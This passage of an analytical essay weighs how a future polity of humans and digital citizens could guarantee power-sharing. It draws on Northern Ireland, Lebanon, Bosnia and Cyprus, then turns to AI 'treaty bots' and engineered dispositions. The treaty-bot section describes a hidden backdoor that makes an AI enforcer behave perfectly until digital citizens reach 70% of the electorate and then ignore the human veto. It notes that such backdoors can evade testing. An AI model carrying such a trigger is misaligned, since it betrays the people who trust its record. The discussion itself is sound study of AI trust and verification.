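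In Northern Ireland, each community had a government it could appeal to, and the two governments wanted roughly the same thing. An international commission under a Canadian general, John de Chastelain, confirmed in 2005 that the IRA had disarmed. The British army could not have confirmed this credibly. The 1998 agreement also planned for a change in the relative size of the two communities. Northern Ireland stays in the United Kingdom until a majority votes to leave, and whichever state governs it must treat both communities impartially. In the 2021 census, people from Catholic backgrounds outnumbered those from Protestant ones for the first time, by about 46% to 43%. Nobody had to renegotiate the settlement, because it already included rules for this change.

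Syria was the guarantor of Lebanon's power-sharing settlement, but it also intervened in the country's politics. Its troops helped to end the civil war in 1990 and were due to pull back within two years under the Taif Agreement, but they stayed until 2005. While they were there, Syria influenced who became president and let Hezbollah keep its weapons when other militias gave theirs up. After the troops left, nobody remained to enforce a compromise. In May 2008 Hezbollah and its allies seized parts of Beirut, and a deal mediated by Qatar gave them and their partners enough ministers to block major decisions.

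Bosnia had the strongest guarantee. About 60,000 NATO-led troops arrived after the Dayton Agreement, and from 1997 the High Representative could impose laws and dismiss elected officials. In 2004 the High Representative, Paddy Ashdown, removed about 60 Bosnian Serb politicians and officials in one day. The war has not resumed. But politicians have little reason to vote for an unpopular law when they know a foreigner will impose it. Three decades of supervision also did not end resistance to it. In 2025 a court convicted Milorad Dodik, the president of Republika Srpska, of defying the High Representative's decisions.

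A guarantor can also become an invader. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed Cyprus's 1960 constitution. In 1974 Greece's military government backed a coup in Cyprus, Turkey invaded, and the island is still divided.

In the study of democratic survival, the presence of peacekeepers did not explain the results for countries after civil wars. Inclusive rules may therefore do some good even without foreign soldiers, though a yes-or-no measure of peacekeeping cannot capture the influence of an official as powerful as the High Representative.

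In the model polity, an arrangement like Northern Ireland's would need one guarantor that humans trusted and another that digital citizens trusted. A neighbouring state with no digital citizens might fill the first role and one with a digital majority the second, if the two states were on good terms. A foreign guarantor could also store backups of the digital citizens. Humans would then gain less by deleting digital citizens, because the guarantor could restore them, but nobody could protect the 10 million humans in the same way.

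Help from foreign guarantors might not work for long. If foreign ministers took three days to arrange a meeting, more than eight years would pass for digital citizens running a thousand times as fast as humans. The digital camp could also outgrow the guarantors. Bostrom and Shulman expect that a society with access to resources in space could quickly dwarf societies without it. They think a race to reach that point may be more likely than an immediate attack, because the winner could then easily coerce everyone else.

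### Treaty bots

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI could do the guarantor's job. A *treaty bot* is an AI system that two parties create to enforce an agreement between them. It could apply terms that are too complicated or subjective for an ordinary contract. In the model polity, a treaty bot might control the switches that cut power to data centres and refuse to operate them without a court order. It might also reject any change to the air-quality laws that lacked human consent. It would have no career to advance, and it would run around the clock, so digital citizens would not have to wait for it.

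A treaty bot enforcing the bargain would also need good judgement, because a rule against policies that "seriously endanger" either camp requires somebody to decide what counts as serious. Bostrom and Shulman think many treaty bots would have to be at least as intelligent as humans. They also note that the same technology could make either minority rights or a tyranny permanent.

The bot is hard to trust because, as with the joint inspector for data centres, one camp might hide a function in it that the other couldn't find. Suppose digital engineers add a hidden instruction for the bot to ignore the human veto once digital citizens reach 70% of the electorate. The bot would behave perfectly until then, and humans would come to rely on it more because of its good record.

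Testing might not reveal the hidden function. If one secret phrase out of a trillion possible phrases activated it, a billion random tests would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding that phrase. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, the maker of a machine-learning model can add a backdoor that no practical amount of outside testing will reveal, and that for some kinds of model even a full inspection will miss it.

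If humans designed the bot and digital citizens only inspected it, humans would still have to worry about their own mistakes. A digital inspector who found an accidental flaw could exploit it ten years later instead of reporting it. The bot might also be too simple to notice cleverer minds evading the agreement.

A bot from the first year might also be far out of date by the tenth, and humans would have to decide again whether to trust it after each upgrade, having fallen further behind each time. Giving the bot a narrow task would reduce the risk. A bot that could only freeze deletions for 48 hours would be easier to check than one that interpreted the whole constitution, and would do less damage if somebody corrupted it.

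Bostrom and Shulman also question how much AI can help people reach an agreement. Treaty bots might help with the commitment problem, but a majority that saw no reason to share power would have no reason to build them.

A treaty bot with human-level judgement might itself be a digital mind with moral standing. If so, it would presumably have a claim to citizenship, and humans would ask why a member of the digital segment was enforcing the agreement. Digital citizens might ask why one of their own had to serve a treaty it had no part in making.

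### Minds designed to keep the bargain

A more radical idea is to build support for the settlement into the digital population. Bostrom and Shulman mention that people could make exact copies of minds committed to enforcing minority rights. In the model polity, the law might require some new digital citizens to have a lasting disposition to uphold protections for humans. Unlike a treaty bot, these minds would vote, hold office and serve in the police.

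They could be a minority of digital voters. In the later state, there are 50 million voters, 10 million of them human. If repealing the protections takes two-thirds of the vote, just under 16.7 million voters can block it. Humans would therefore need about 6.7 million digital allies, fewer than one in five of the 36 million new digital citizens. If the digital population kept growing until the human vote hardly counted, a committed third of the digital electorate would be enough.

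That third could be hard to maintain. Suppose 40% of digital citizens have the disposition and their number doubles every year, while the number without it grows by a factor of 2.2. The share with the disposition would fall below a third in just over three years. Bostrom and Shulman warn that, without regulation, whatever reproduces fastest in the short run will override the values of existing electorates. The law would have to control copying as well as design, and officials would have to verify the disposition, where they would again face the problem of hidden functions.

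The main moral objection is that such support would be *engineered consent*. People normally take agreement as evidence that an arrangement is fair, because those who agreed could have refused. If a designer chose a mind's attitude before the mind existed, the mind's approval mostly shows what the designer wanted. Bostrom and Shulman say informed consent does not reliably protect AIs in such cases. They also worry that one unusually compliant mind might copy itself into a huge, exploited underclass.

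One reply is that there may be no way to avoid designing an AI with particular motivations, and Bostrom and Shulman do not think doing so is generally wrong. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect that if artificial persons ever exist, it will most likely be because someone deliberately built them to have a stable sense of justice. A digital citizen's values would then come from design choices, whether or not the designers had the settlement in mind. Human parents also try to raise children who won't harm their neighbours, and few people think this makes the children's decency worthless.

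Much depends on which disposition designers give digital minds. Citizens can fairly expect each other to refuse to kill or endanger any person, human or digital, but a wish to put human interests first would make digital citizens support their own subordination. One test is whether humans would accept the same disposition in their own children. This test would allow a strong reluctance to poison the air or delete a mind, but not a built-in preference for human parties. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, following Rawls, describe persons as "self-authenticating sources of valid claims", meaning that they can make demands on their own behalf. A mind that could never complain about the settlement would lack this part of what makes a person a citizen.

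The digital camp would object to even the milder version on political grounds. If a human majority required it in the first year, digital politicians could say that humans were packing the electorate with voters of their own design. They might respond by commissioning minds with the opposite loyalty, or by editing the disposition out once they controlled the schools. The requirement would be easier to defend if both camps had to agree on its wording and if existing digital citizens could adopt the disposition voluntarily. Bostrom and Shulman think AIs may be owed compensation for restrictions that protect the public, and minds burdened with the disposition for everyone's benefit would have a similar claim.

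Another risk is that today's humans might write a rule about electricity or land that later turns out to be foolish or cruel, and a third of the electorate would be unable to see the case for repealing it. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that remove the will to reverse them. The disposition could instead be a strong presumption that a mind could set aside after hearing the evidence and waiting for a fixed period. This would give humans a weaker guarantee, because a digital majority might eventually persuade the committed minds. But those minds could then refuse to enforce a human protection that had become an excuse for harming digital citizens.
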